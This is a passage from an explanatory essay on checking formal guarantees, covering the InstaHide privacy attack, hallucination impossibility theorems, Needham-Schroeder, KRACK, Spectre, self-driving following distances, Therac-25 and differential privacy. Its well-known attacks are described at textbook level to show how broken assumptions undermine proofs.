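where x₁ and x₂ are the private images, the other x's are public, the λ's are the weights, σ is a list of random signs, and ∘ means multiplying pixel by pixel. Take k = 4, weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and four images whose values at some pixel are 0.5, −0.2, 0.6 and −0.8. The mixture at that pixel is 0.18, and the encoding contains 0.18 or −0.18 with equal probability. Each round of training uses new companion images, weights and signs.

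On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, a network trained with k = 4 classified 90.7% of test images correctly. Ordinary training achieved 94.8%, and a method based on differential privacy achieved 72.0%.

The privacy claims were less clear. Huang and colleagues called the method an encryption and the random choices a "one-time secret key". They described encodings of different images as "indistinguishable", which in cryptography means that no feasible attacker can tell them apart noticeably more often than by guessing. Their evidence was that histograms of the encodings looked alike and that a statistical test could not easily separate them. They also argued that an attacker might have to search through every combination of public images, about 10¹⁴ of them for ten million images and k = 4. In support, they related the search to a problem believed to be hard for the worst possible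 choice of pixels, though they acknowledged that real photographs are not the worst case. A worst-case result shows only that some set of images is hard to recover, and a patient's scan may not be in that set.

Carlini (2020), in *InstaHide Disappointingly Wins Bell Labs Prize, 2nd Place*, objected that the InstaHide paper never defined privacy, so no experiment could refute its claim. A definition would state what the attacker sees, what the attacker is trying to learn, and how much success counts as a breach. The objection is a little too strong, because the paper, at least in a version revised after the attack, conjectures that attackers will find it hard to work out which encodings came from the same image, and hard to recover the image. Those tasks are definite, although the paper doesn't quantify "hard". The team also published a challenge to recover 100 secret images from 5,000 encodings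 made with k = 6. Carlini accepts that the challenge was refutable, but points out that it came four months after the team began presenting the method publicly.

Carlini and eight co-authors solved the challenge the week after its release, at first by exploiting an insecure random number generator in the team's code. Carlini, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?*, also describe a general attack that does not need this flaw:

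1. *Remove the signs.* The attacker takes the absolute value of every pixel, so that 0.18 and −0.18 both become 0.18. This loses nothing, because the random signs carried no information. Carlini shows that a picture of a cat is still plainly a cat after this treatment.
2. *Group the encodings.* A neural network trained on other images judges whether two encodings share a private image. It was right for 91% of new pairs. A second network, which compares an encoding with four members of a group, was right 96% of the time.
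3. *Solve for the images.* Each private image occurs in about 100 encodings. The attacker can read most of the weights from the published labels, because InstaHide mixes the labels in the same proportions. The public images act as noise, and the attacker searches for the 100 private images that leave as little noise as possible.

The attack produced close visual copies of all 100 images. The team could check them against the originals, which the random-number attack had recovered. Carlini says the general attack costs less than $20 in rented computing. A larger k, which was supposed to increase security, improves the reconstructions because the sum of many public images behaves more like regular noise. Releasing only one encoding of each image does not reliably protect it either. With k = 4 and knowledge of the public images, a different attack identified all three public images in the mixture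 in 69% of cases and could then subtract them.

Carlini and colleagues had to supply the missing definition before they could prove anything about such schemes in general. Privacy alone is easy to achieve, since an encoding that turns every image into zeros reveals nothing, but nobody can learn from the result. Leaving every image unchanged keeps the data useful but provides no privacy. They therefore asked whether one encoding can be both useful and private, and defined privacy through a game. The attacker chooses two datasets that differ in one image, which has the same label in both. A referee picks one dataset at random and encodes it, and the attacker guesses which one was encoded.

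Carlini and colleagues proved that if models trained on the encoded data reach even 51% accuracy on a choice of two labels, some attacker beats chance in this game by about 1/(3n), where n is the number of images. The proof uses two datasets labelled by opposite rules. An attacker can tell their encodings apart by training a model on the encoding and checking which rule the model follows. One dataset can be turned into the other through about 3n small changes, each replacing one image and keeping its label. Since the two datasets are easy to tell apart, at least one of these changes must account for about 1/(3n) of the difference. With 100 images, that attacker would guess right about 50.3% of the time. This leak is tiny but far larger than cryptographers allow, so the theorem rules out privacy of cryptographic strength for any useful encoding. They also proved that the leak is much larger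 for encodings that support many different classification tasks. They state that neither result excludes an encoding that meets the weaker goal of preventing reconstruction.

In December 2020, a month after the attack became public, InstaHide won second place in the Bell Labs Prize. Schultz (2020), in *Bell Lab Prize honors Princeton team*, reports that the competition drew 208 proposals and second place was worth $50,000. Carlini called the award a grave error and at first criticised the team for staying in the competition. He then added a correction, noting that the team had told the prize committee about the attack before it made the award. Zhao Song, one of InstaHide's inventors, told Schultz that the team was still trying to understand exactly how secure the system was.

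The team replied that InstaHide's security, like that of other cryptography, rests on a conjecture that some problem is hard, and that they had released the challenge so that others could investigate it. They had never intended InstaHide to be as strong as RSA, a widely used encryption method, they said. The point about conjectures is fair, since RSA has no proof of security either, and a public challenge is a good way to test a conjecture. But RSA's users know which problem an attacker has to solve and how large the key is, so they can recognise a successful attack and switch to a larger key. A hospital told only that InstaHide is weaker than RSA still wouldn't know what InstaHide protects. The revised paper is more specific in one respect. It points out that in typical use an attacker sees only gradients, the adjustments computed during training, and that the attack does not apply there,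 which others can test. The original claim that used the word "indistinguishable" was definite but wrong. The word "private" was pseudo-rigorous until the challenge gave it a meaning.

### A standard that every language model fails

In ordinary usage, a language model hallucinates when it produces a plausible but false statement. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, proved that no model can avoid hallucination under a precise definition. They assume a computable function f that gives the one correct output for every possible input. A model hallucinates with respect to f if, at every stage of its training, it gives a wrong output for at least one of the infinitely many possible inputs.

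For any one f, this definition does distinguish between systems. If the correct output is always "no", a program that always prints "no" never hallucinates, and one that prints "yes" does. But no system can be free from error for *every* computable f. The proof uses diagonalisation. Let h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on be the stages of the model's training, and s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on the possible inputs. If f is chosen so that f(sᵢ) differs from hᵢ(sᵢ) for every i, each stage is wrong on at least one input. If f(sᵢ) also differs from the outputs of all earlier stages on sᵢ, each stage is wrong on infinitely many inputs.

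The same construction defeats any program. Web Directions' *The Problem with “Mathematically Proven” Claims About LLMs* points out that a pocket calculator also hallucinates by this standard. A model that errs once in a billion questions and one that errs on every question both fail, so the theorem doesn't help in choosing between them. The proof also constructs f only to contradict the model, which gives no reason to think that f matches the true answers to questions people ask.

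Xu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that nobody can eliminate hallucination in the real world, and that language models without outside aids cannot be used automatically for any safety-critical decision. The theorem doesn't support these conclusions for a given task, because it shows only that some f defeats the model. Their results on specific tasks, such as listing every string of n letters from a two-letter alphabet, are more informative. There are 2^n such strings, more than a trillion for n = 40, so a model whose running time grows only polynomially with n must fail once n is large enough.

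The paper acknowledges other limits. The theorem does not apply to models that get information from search engines, databases or other tools, and a model can avoid hallucinating by never answering. The theorem also doesn't explain errors on problems within a model's computing ability, and it offers little insight into probabilities. According to Web Directions, popular accounts repeated the conclusion without its conditions.

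In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) accept that a model can be wrong on infinitely many inputs, but show that those inputs may almost never occur. For instance, there are infinitely many whole numbers above 20, but if 1 comes up with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, 3 with probability 1/8 and so on, a number above 20 comes up less than once in a million draws. Suzuki and colleagues prove that one training method can make the probability of a wrong answer as small as anyone likes, whatever the correct answers are, given enough correct training examples from the same source as the later questions.

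Suzuki and colleagues' training method is rote memorisation. The program stores every question with its answer and returns an empty string for anything new. Very long questions are rare, and there are only finitely many short ones, so a large enough collection will contain nearly every question that comes up. That collection may have to be absurdly large, since 27 characters can form more than 10¹⁴³ different strings of length 100. Suzuki and colleagues acknowledge this, show that no method can do much better in the worst case under such weak assumptions, and do not recommend using the memoriser. Their theorem succeeds as a rebuttal because it shows that infinitely many errors need not matter in practice. But neither their theorem nor that of Xu and colleagues is evidence about whether an actual model is reliable.

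A hospital choosing a model would learn more from a property such as "gives a wrong answer to at most 1% of the questions our pharmacists receive". Some models could meet it and others fail, and the pharmacists could find out which by checking a random sample of each model's answers.

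## Listing the assumptions about the world and the attacker

Even with the right specification and meaningful definitions, a theorem applies only where its assumptions hold. The lift proof does not guarantee safety if the door sensor reports "shut" too early. The next check is to list every assumption, note who establishes it and how, and work out what happens to the conclusion if that assumption is slightly wrong.

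A reviewer can find the assumptions built into the formal model by going through it piece by piece and asking what it leaves out. The lift model, for example, assumes that the door is never half-closed, and it treats time as irrelevant by leaving it out. In security proofs, the list of things an attacker can do is an assumption of this kind, because the theorem covers only attackers who do nothing else.

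The reviewer then labels each assumption. It is *checked* if someone has tested or proved it in advance, *monitored* if a device watches for violations while the system runs, *plausible* if people merely have reason to believe it, and *known to be false* if it plainly does not hold. For the lift, part of the list might look like this:

| Assumption | Who establishes it, and how | Label | If it is slightly wrong |
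|---|---|---|---|
| The door is shut and the motor off when the power comes on | The controller tests both and refuses to run otherwise | Checked | The proof by induction loses its starting point |
| The door sensor is right | A second sensor, and the controller stops the motor if the two disagree | Monitored | One bad sensor stops the lift, but two that fail alike could let it run with the door open |
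| Nobody forces the door by hand | Nobody | Plausible | The door can open while the motor runs |
| The door is always either shut or open | Nobody, since a real door takes seconds to close | Known to be false | Harmless if the sensor reports "shut" only when the door has fully closed |

The last row shows that a false assumption can be acceptable if it errs on the safe side. The controller treats a half-closed door as open and keeps the motor off. The same simplification would be dangerous if the sensor reported "shut" as soon as the door began to move.

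### Honest participants in the Needham-Schroeder protocol

In 1978 Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published a protocol that lets two computers on a network confirm each other's identity. It uses public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message with Bob's public key but only Bob can decrypt it. Once Alice and Bob have each other's public keys, they exchange three more messages. The random numbers here are shortened for readability, since real ones are too long to guess.

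1. Alice picks a random number, 71, and sends Bob "71, Alice", encrypted with Bob's key.
2. Bob picks a random number, 38, and sends Alice "71, 38", encrypted with Alice's key.
3. Alice sends Bob "38", encrypted with Bob's key.

Only Bob could have read the 71 in Alice's message, so when it comes back she concludes that she is talking to Bob. Bob likewise concludes that he is talking to Alice, because only she could have read the 38.

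Burrows, Abadi and Needham (1989), in *A Logic of Authentication*, turned this reasoning into a formal derivation. Their logic has rules about belief. For example, if Alice believes that only she and Bob know a secret, and she receives an encrypted message containing it, she may believe that the message came from Bob. They wrote down what each side believes at the start and derived what each believes at the end, including that the other side accepts the random numbers as shared secrets. Writing down the starting beliefs exposed one weakness, that each side must assume without proof that the public key it receives is current. They also stated near the beginning that they made "no attempt to deal with the authentication of an untrustworthy principal", meaning a dishonest participant.

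Six years later, *An attack on the Needham-Schroeder public-key authentication protocol* (Lowe, 1995) showed what a dishonest participant could do. Suppose Alice starts a session with Mallory, an ordinary network user with a public key.

1. Alice sends Mallory "71, Alice", encrypted with Mallory's key.
2. Mallory decrypts this, encrypts "71, Alice" with Bob's key, and sends it to Bob while posing as Alice.
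3. Bob replies to Alice with "71, 38", encrypted with Alice's key. Mallory intercepts the reply but cannot read it.
4. Mallory forwards the reply to Alice unchanged. It contains her 71, so she takes it for Mallory's answer.
5. Alice sends "38" to Mallory, encrypted with Mallory's key, to complete their session.
6. Mallory decrypts the 38, encrypts it with Bob's key, and sends it to Bob.

Bob now believes he is talking to Alice. Lowe points out that if Bob is a bank, Mallory can include the two numbers in a request to transfer £1,000 from Alice's account, and Bob will accept it.

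The attack worked because one of the 1989 derivation's starting assumptions failed, namely Bob's belief that his random number is a secret between him and Alice. That was true when Bob chose the 38, but Alice gave it away in step 5 because nothing in the message showed that Bob had chosen it. Mallory broke no encryption, and the derivation contains no false step. It remains useful on a network whose users all trust each other, but on an open network, one dishonest user among thousands is enough to defeat it. Assumptions about attackers differ in general from assumptions about nature, because a rare sensor failure may cause only rare accidents, while an attacker looks for the rare case and makes it happen.

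Adding Bob's name to his reply repairs the protocol, because Alice then sees "Bob" where she expects "Mallory" and stops. Lowe conjectured that the repaired protocol was safe, apart from attacks that exploit the encryption method. In *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR*, Lowe then used a program called FDR to search a model of a small system running the protocol. FDR found the attack on the original version and none on the repaired one, and Lowe proved that if the small system is secure, so is a system of any size.

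### A gap between two proofs in Wi-Fi encryption

In 2017, the WPA2 protocol protected almost all secured Wi-Fi networks. When a phone joins a network, the phone and the router exchange four messages, called the four-way handshake, to confirm that both know the password and to agree on a fresh encryption key. In *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (2017), Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens note that researchers had proved that this key stays secret and that the encryption protocol is secure, and that nobody had found an attack other than password guessing in over a decade. They then present an attack that worked against every modern protected network they considered.

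The phone installs the new key when it receives the third message, and confirms this with the fourth. If the fourth message gets lost, the router sends the third again, and the phone installs the same key a second time. Each installation resets the phone's packet counter to its starting value. An attacker within radio range can force the second installation by blocking the fourth message.

The reset matters because the key and the packet counter together determine the keystream, a string of bits that the phone combines with the data. Each bit of the encrypted packet is 1 if the data bit and the keystream bit differ, and 0 if they are equal. Suppose the keystream is 0110. A packet with the data 1010 goes out as 1100. After the reset, a packet with the data 0011 uses the same keystream and goes out as 0101. Much network traffic is predictable, so guessing the first packet's data is often easy.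 An attacker who guesses it can compare 1010 with 1100 to recover the keystream 0110, then combine the keystream with 0101 to get the second packet's data, 0011.

Both theorems remained true. The attacker never learns the key, so the handshake proof still holds. The encryption is secure as long as the counter never repeats under the same key, but here it repeated. The handshake proof did not rule this out, because it covered the key's secrecy but not its installation. An assumptions audit would have listed this condition for the encryption proof and shown that nobody had established it.

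The Wi-Fi standard sensibly suggested clearing the key from memory after installing it, but on some devices this made the effects of the gap worse. Phones with Android 6.0 or later followed the suggestion, so when the third message came again, they read the key from the cleared memory and installed one made entirely of zeros. About half of all Android devices at the time behaved this way.

Manufacturers could repair their products without replacing WPA2 by installing each key only once. But in 2018 Vanhoef and Piessens found new variants of the attack that got around some of the repairs they had proposed. Other researchers later built a more detailed model of WPA2 in which an attacker can exploit repeated counters. The model reproduces the attacks when the repairs are left out, and the researchers proved that certain repairs keep the keys secret and that the handshake still confirms both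 identities.

### Spectre, Meltdown and the hardware model

Proofs that one program cannot read another's data depend on a model of the processor. Such models usually describe what each instruction does to registers and memory, as the manufacturer's manual does. They leave out how long an instruction takes and any work the processor starts and later abandons. In January 2018, researchers disclosed two families of attack, Spectre and Meltdown, that steal secrets by exploiting the behavior these models omit.

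When a program reaches a check whose result is not yet available, a modern processor guesses the result and continues. If the guess was wrong, it discards the work that followed and starts again from the check. The registers and memory end up as if the wrong guess had never happened, but the cache, a small, fast store for recently used data, keeps what the processor loaded in the meantime.

One form of Spectre attacks a program that looks up items 0 to 15 in a list and rejects any higher number.

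1. The attacker makes many valid requests, until the processor learns to guess that the check will succeed.
2. The attacker asks for item 5,000, a place in memory that happens to hold part of a password.
3. Before the check finishes, the processor reads the value there, say 83, and uses it to load row 83 of a table with 256 rows.
4. The check fails and the processor discards its work, but row 83 stays in the cache.
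5. The attacker times a read from each row. Row 83 is the fastest, so the secret value is 83.

A proof that this program never reads past item 15 can be valid, because the read in step 3 never happens in the model. Meltdown is more direct. On many Intel processors, a program could request data belonging to the operating system, and the processor would start using the data before it blocked the request. The usual defence removed most of the operating system's memory from the map of addresses that ordinary programs use, which made some programs slower.

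Many lists of assumptions include "the hardware is correct", and these attacks show how little that can guarantee. The affected processors still did what their manuals promised about registers and memory. The attacks violated the unwritten assumption that nothing outside the manual's description carries information from one program to another. The confidentiality theorem for seL4 had explicitly excluded timing, so a reader of its assumptions at least knew that this kind of leak was possible.

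The model can include such leaks. The attacker then sees every address the program touches, including those touched after a wrong guess, and the proof has to show that these addresses do not depend on secrets. The list-lookup program would fail because the row it loads depends on the password. The new theorem would still depend on a list of what the attacker can see, which might omit electricity consumption, for example.

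### A safe following distance for self-driving cars

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) for Mobileye, a maker of driving systems. They point out that no car can guarantee that it will never be in an accident, since it may be boxed in on a motorway when another driver swerves into it. RSS instead aims to guarantee that the car never causes an accident. One of its rules sets the minimum distance to the car in front:

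d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2B)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's response time, a is the most it might accelerate during that time, b is the braking it can be sure of, and B is the hardest the front car might brake. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it reacts, and the third is its braking distance. The last term is the front car's braking distance, which is subtracted because it reduces the gap the rear car needs. If the result is negative, the distance is zero.

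Suppose two cars are travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h), ρ is half a second, and a, b and B are 0.3g, 0.6g and 1g, where g is the acceleration of a falling object, 9.81 m/s². Then d is 12.5 + 0.4 + 59.5 − 31.9 = 40.5 metres.

The proof considers the worst case, in which the front car brakes at B while the rear car accelerates for the full response time and then brakes at b. If the front car brakes harder than the rear one, the gap can only shrink from the moment their speeds are equal until both have stopped. The smallest gap therefore occurs either at the start or when both cars have stopped, and the formula ensures that the final gap is not negative.

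The value of b depends on the tyres, the brakes and the road. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, calculated the distance for many combinations of braking figures. These are their results for the speeds and response time above, with a front car that can brake at 1g:

| Braking the rear car can be sure of | Safe distance in metres |
|---|---|
| 1g | 16.7 |
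| 0.6g | 40.5 |
| 0.5g | 52.4 |
| 0.3g | 100.1 |
| 0.1g | 338.2 |
| 0.05g (ice) | 695.3 |

Suppose the car keeps a gap of 40.5 metres because its software assumes it can brake at 0.6g, but the road is damp and it can brake at only 0.5g. In the worst case, it hits the stationary car in front at about 39 km/h. A small error in the assumed braking can therefore cause a serious crash despite the guarantee. The car could avoid this by always assuming ice, but few passengers or other drivers would tolerate a gap of almost 700 metres on a summer day.

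Koopman and colleagues list many reasons why b and B might be wrong. Brakes fade when they overheat, a puddle can wet them, and owners fit stronger brakes or grippier tyres. A slope reduces braking, and so does a curve, because turning uses some of the tyres' grip. The front car might stop on a cleared track through the snow while the rear car, slightly to one side, slides on ice. Some events break the assumptions outright, such as a boulder that stops the front car dead, or a front car that slides backwards down an icy hill.

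Koopman and colleagues also found an error in the formula and added a term to correct it. The proof assumes that the front car brakes harder than the rear one, but the theorem does not state this condition. If the front car can brake at only 0.3g and the rear car at 1g, the formula gives a negative distance, so the cars may drive bumper to bumper. But the rear car may speed up for half a second while the front car brakes, and it needs a gap of 1.4 metres to avoid a collision. The formula misses this because it compares only the cars' final positions, and the rear car would stop well behind the front one.

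Mobileye had partly answered the criticism about braking figures in advance. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues state that the guarantee fails if the front car brakes harder than B. They add that raising B makes the assumption safer but the driving more timid. If B were infinite, the car would have to treat every moving car in front as if it were stationary. They propose that regulators choose the figures, including separate ones for wet, icy or snowy roads. In *Paving the Way Toward Safer Roads for All*, Shashua (2017) replied to other early critics that machines "always know their reaction time and braking power". He also reported that RSS could handle all 37 types of accident in a US government study, which covered 99.4% of about six million crashes.

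The answer about regulation is reasonable, because somebody has to choose how much caution is enough, and a public number is better than a secret one. The claim that machines always know their braking power is much weaker, because a car cannot measure the grip of road it has not yet reached. The study of 37 accident types is evidence that RSS assigns blame sensibly, but not that a car will know its braking power when it needs to.

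Koopman and colleagues propose dividing driving conditions into many small sets, such as "dry, flat motorway at 54 to 56 mph", and proving a safe distance for the worst case within each. The car then estimates which set it is in. If it mistakes black ice for dry road, the proof it relies on is still valid but applies to the wrong conditions. The proposal's main merit is that it separates the proof from the guesswork, so a reviewer can examine the guesswork on its own. Intel, which owned Mobileye, funded this work and employed one of its authors, so the proposal is friendly criticism.

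Monitoring helps with some of this. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) proves RSS's following rule in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software with physical motion. The researchers used the proved model to derive monitors that check whether a simulated car behaves as the model assumes. A similar monitor in a real car could detect that the car was braking less than expected. But if it first detects this during an emergency stop, the warning comes too late, so Koopman and colleagues suggest that cars might test their brakes occasionally while driving.

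### Zenil's theorem on self-improving language models

Impossibility proofs need the same audit. In *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs*, Zenil (2026) considers a language model trained in rounds, partly on text that the previous version wrote. Zenil concludes that the model degrades under one main condition, that αₜ, the fraction of training data in round t that is fresh from the outside world, shrinks towards zero.

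One reason is that rare facts disappear. Suppose a fact occurs in one of every million texts, and each round trains a new model on a million texts written by the previous one. The fact has about a 37% chance of being missing from a given round, and once it is gone, a model that learns only from its predecessor cannot recover it.

Another reason is that errors add up. Take any average that the model should reproduce, such as the typical length of a sentence. If μₜ is the model's value, μ the true one, and ξₜ a random error from training, then

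μₜ₊₁ = (1 − αₜ)μₜ + αₜμ + ξₜ.

With no fresh data, the new value is the old value plus another error. If the errors are independent with typical size σ, the total error is typically 10σ after 100 rounds and 100σ after 10,000. Fresh data pulls the value back towards the truth, so the typical error levels off at about 7σ if αₜ stays at 1%, and at about 2.3σ if it stays at 10%. The conclusion depends strongly on the condition, because even a small constant supply of fresh data keeps the drift bounded. Zenil also proves that an idealised model that makes no training errors converges to the truth if the share of fresh data stays constant.

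A less visible assumption is that the errors stay the same size. If they came only from sampling, and each round used twice as much text as the last, their variances would be σ², σ²/2, σ²/4 and so on. These add up to less than 2σ², so the drift would stay small even with no fresh data.

Zenil defends the main condition by arguing that a machine that improves itself without limit would eventually have to rely on its own output. But a system can learn from its own output with the help of an outside check. A program that plays Go against itself learns from who won, and a model that writes proofs learns from whether a proof assistant accepts them. Zenil concedes that the results do not cover systems whose correct answers are built into a formal, executable environment. For open-ended tasks, Zenil replies that no perfect check exists and that a learned judge would collapse too. Zenil states this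 without proving it, and overlooks that an imperfect judge trained on people's ratings still brings in outside information.

Web Directions traces what happened to the condition as the result spread. The blog post "AI Cannot Self Improve and Math behind PROVES IT!" said the paper had shown that self-improvement is mathematically impossible. Web Directions contrasts this with a version of the paper that states, "The results do not prove that all forms of recursive self-improvement collapse." It adds that successful methods, such as training on unit tests and proof checkers, all use outside signals, so the condition is known to be false for them.

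The blogger deserves most of the blame, but the paper's wording contributed. The January 2026 version has "Why AGI, ASI and the Singularity Are Not Near" in its title, and it extends the collapse results to current statistical deep learning "without loss of generality". The title does not mention that the theorem depends on a vanishing supply of fresh data.

### What a good list looks like

A good list describes each assumption precisely enough that someone could find it to be false. "The brakes function normally" is a poor entry, because a maker could call almost any brakes normal. A better entry for the car in the example would be:

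*On the road in use, the car can brake at 0.6g or more. The maker tests this each year on dry asphalt. The car does not measure grip between stops. At 0.5g, the worst case is a collision at about 39 km/h.*

This entry shows a buyer in a snowy country that the maker's test does not cover their roads. It also gives an engineer a reason to add a sensor.

The list should include what the model leaves out, such as timing or dishonest users, because those omissions are also assumptions. If a guarantee combines several proofs, the list should show which proof or test establishes each condition that another proof needs. A condition that no proof or test establishes, such as a Wi-Fi key being installed only once, needs its own entry.

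The most important assumptions also belong in the headline claim. "Language models degrade if they learn less and less from outside data" is still short, and it would have been much harder to misquote than "AI cannot self-improve".

No list of assumptions is complete, because people can't list possibilities they haven't thought of. Before 2018, few reviewers would have asked what a processor leaves in its cache after a wrong prediction. The list therefore needs a date and someone responsible for updating it, so that users can find out whether their guarantee still applies when researchers discover a new kind of attack.

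## Tracing where the numbers come from

Some of the assumptions behind a guarantee are numbers, like the braking figures for cars, and a precise number can look well founded even if somebody made it up. The next check is to sort every constant in the guarantee into one of four groups. A constant is *derived* if it follows from a calculation the reader can repeat, *measured* if someone observed it and reports how, *chosen for a stated reason* if people had to decide on it and explain why they chose it, and *unexplained* otherwise. The reviewer also works out how much the conclusion changes when each constant changes.

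For example, the lift inspector who watched 3,000 trips without a fault concluded, with 95% confidence, that the fault rate was below one in 1,000. The inspector counted the 3,000 trips, chose 95% because many fields use it, and calculated the one in 1,000 from those two numbers. If the inspector had missed half the trips, the bound would double, but raising the confidence from 95% to 99% would increase it by only about half.

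### A safety score with three weights

Suppose a consultancy certifies a lift as safe if it scores at least 75 on the formula 0.4D + 0.35B + 0.25E, where D, B and E are marks out of 100 for the doors, the brake and the emergency alarm. In the last column of the table, 0.04 of the weight is moved from the doors to the brake.

| | Doors | Brake | Alarm | Score | Score with weights 0.36, 0.39, 0.25 |
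|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift A | 90 | 60 | 80 | 77.0 | 75.8 |
| Lift B | 70 | 85 | 70 | 75.25 | 75.85 |

Lift A ranks as safer under the consultancy's weights, but B ranks as safer under the slightly different ones. So a buyer needs to know why the doors have a weight of 0.4 and not 0.36. There could be a good reason, such as doors causing 40% of lift injuries. If there is none, the ranking is only the consultancy's opinion, and the two decimal places make it look like a measurement. The weights would matter much less if A had the higher mark in every column, because A would then rank higher whatever they were.

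The pass mark of 75 needs a reason too. A lift with perfect marks for its doors and alarm but only 30 for its brake scores 75.5 overall and passes. Few engineers would call it safe, because good doors and a good alarm can't make up for a brake that may not stop the cabin from falling.

### The Therac-25 fault tree

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) built the Therac-25, a machine that treated cancer with electrons or X-rays. The X-ray mode needed an electron beam about 100 times as strong as the electron mode did, so a turntable had to place a device in the beam's path to spread and weaken it. The previous model had separate circuits and mechanical locks to guard against mistakes. AECL left many of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software.

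In March 1983 AECL analysed the new Therac-25 with a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to the events that could cause it and combines their probabilities. Leveson and Turner (1993) report in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* that AECL assigned "Computer selects wrong energy" a probability of 10⁻¹¹, or one in 100 billion, and "Computer selects wrong mode" a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁹, or one in 250 million. AECL's report did not justify either number. It also stated that the analysis excluded any remaining programming errors, so the two figures apparently covered only faults in the computer's hardware.

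Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses, though only eleven machines were in use. Leveson's *Medical Devices* describes one of the accidents, at a clinic in Tyler, Texas. The operator typed "x" for X-rays, noticed the mistake and changed it to "e" for electrons. The machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54" and showed an underdose, so she continued the treatment. The prescribed dose was 180 rads. Later simulations suggested that the patient had received between 16,500 and 25,000, and he died five months after the accident. Leveson notes that the software had worked tens of thousands of times before it overdosed anyone. That record is good enough for many purposes, but it is far worse than one error in 250 million.

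AECL made matters worse with another number. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, it suspected a faulty switch on the turntable but could not reproduce the fault. It improved the switch arrangement and announced that the machine was safer "by at least five orders of magnitude", a factor of 100,000. When a clinic in Yakima, Washington, reported a suspected overdose a few months later, AECL cited this figure as one reason for believing that its machine could not be responsible, and did not investigate. The Tyler accident happened within weeks of its reply.

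Leveson suggests that the factor may have come from multiplying by the typical failure probability of such a switch, about 10⁻⁵. That calculation assumes that the switch fails independently of the other safeguards. It would also be irrelevant if the switch did not cause the overdose, and Leveson and Turner think the cause was probably software.

AECL's later analysis assigned every software event a failure rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour, based on the machine's history. This was an improvement because the number at least had a source. *Safety analysis of the Therac-25*, which accompanies Leveson and Turner's article, objects that using one rate for all software errors is like using one rate for every possible failure of a car. But AECL also had a consultant inspect the code and added hardware locks that worked without the computer, so safety depended much less on whether the number was right.

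### Why testing cannot support very small failure rates

No feasible amount of testing could have justified figures as small as those of 1983. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, testers would need to run it for ln(20) × 10⁹ hours without a failure, which is about three billion hours, or 342,000 years. This follows from the lift inspector's formula, with hours in place of trips, if the failure rate is constant. Running 10,000 copies at once would reduce the time to 34 years, but a single failure would raise the total needed to 4.7 billion hours.

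A reviewer can use the same formula in reverse, by dividing the number of failure-free hours by three. AECL's quality assurance manager told users that the Therac-25 software had been used for 2,700 hours. Even if nothing had gone wrong in that time, those hours would have supported only a claim of less than one failure in 900 hours.

Two articles from 1993 examine ways to avoid such long tests. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli, considers extrapolating from the rate at which a program improves as programmers remove its bugs. In one experiment, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. They extended this trend to a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, with ten inputs a second. The programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last one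 alone would take about 340,000 years.

Another idea is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the majority decide. If each version fails on one input in a million, and they fail independently, at least two fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. At one input a second, that is roughly one failure in 90 million hours. Without independence, the chance of failure could be as high as about 1% per hour. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence would predict. A likely reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, is that some inputs are hard for everyone. Even a test that found no joint failures would have to run for an impractically long time to show that they are rare enough.

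Littlewood and Strigini also ask what an observer with no prior knowledge should expect after t₀ hours without a failure. Under their model of ignorance, the chance of surviving another t hours is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is an even chance of surviving another 1,000, but only about one chance in a million of surviving another billion. Expecting more requires other evidence. A good record with earlier products is fairly weak evidence, because by a similar calculation ten successes out of ten still leave one chance in 12 that the next product falls short. A proof can support a stronger belief, but Littlewood and Strigini point out that proofs can also contain errors.

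These limits vary from system to system. Butler and Finelli calculate that about 16 months of testing would meet their target for a program that receives only one input a day, if testers can run ten a second. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that quantification is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not practical in all. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, note that faster computers now permit much longer simulated tests. The doubt is then whether the simulator is realistic and whether the software that checks the test results is correct.

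### Epsilon in differential privacy

Differential privacy has a precisely defined parameter, ε (epsilon), but people still have to choose its value. A method is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets that differ in one person's record, no result is more than e^ε times as likely with one dataset as with the other. The value of ε therefore limits how much anyone can learn from the result about whether a particular person's record is in the data. Many methods satisfy a slightly weaker version, which lets a probability exceed the limit by δ, often one in 100,000.

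A survey with deliberately unreliable answers shows what different values of ε mean. Each person answers yes or no to an embarrassing question, and a device flips the answer with probability f before sending it. The device sends "yes" with probability 1 − f if the true answer is yes, and with probability f if it is no. The ratio of these probabilities is (1 − f)/f, so setting it equal to e^ε gives f = 1/(1 + e^ε). The last column shows how far one reply can raise an observer's estimated probability that a person's true answer is yes, starting from 1%.

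| ε | e^ε | Answers the device flips | A suspicion of 1% can rise to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 27% | 2.7% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 1 in 2,982 | 96.8% |
| 14 | 1.2 million | 1 in 1.2 million | 99.99% |

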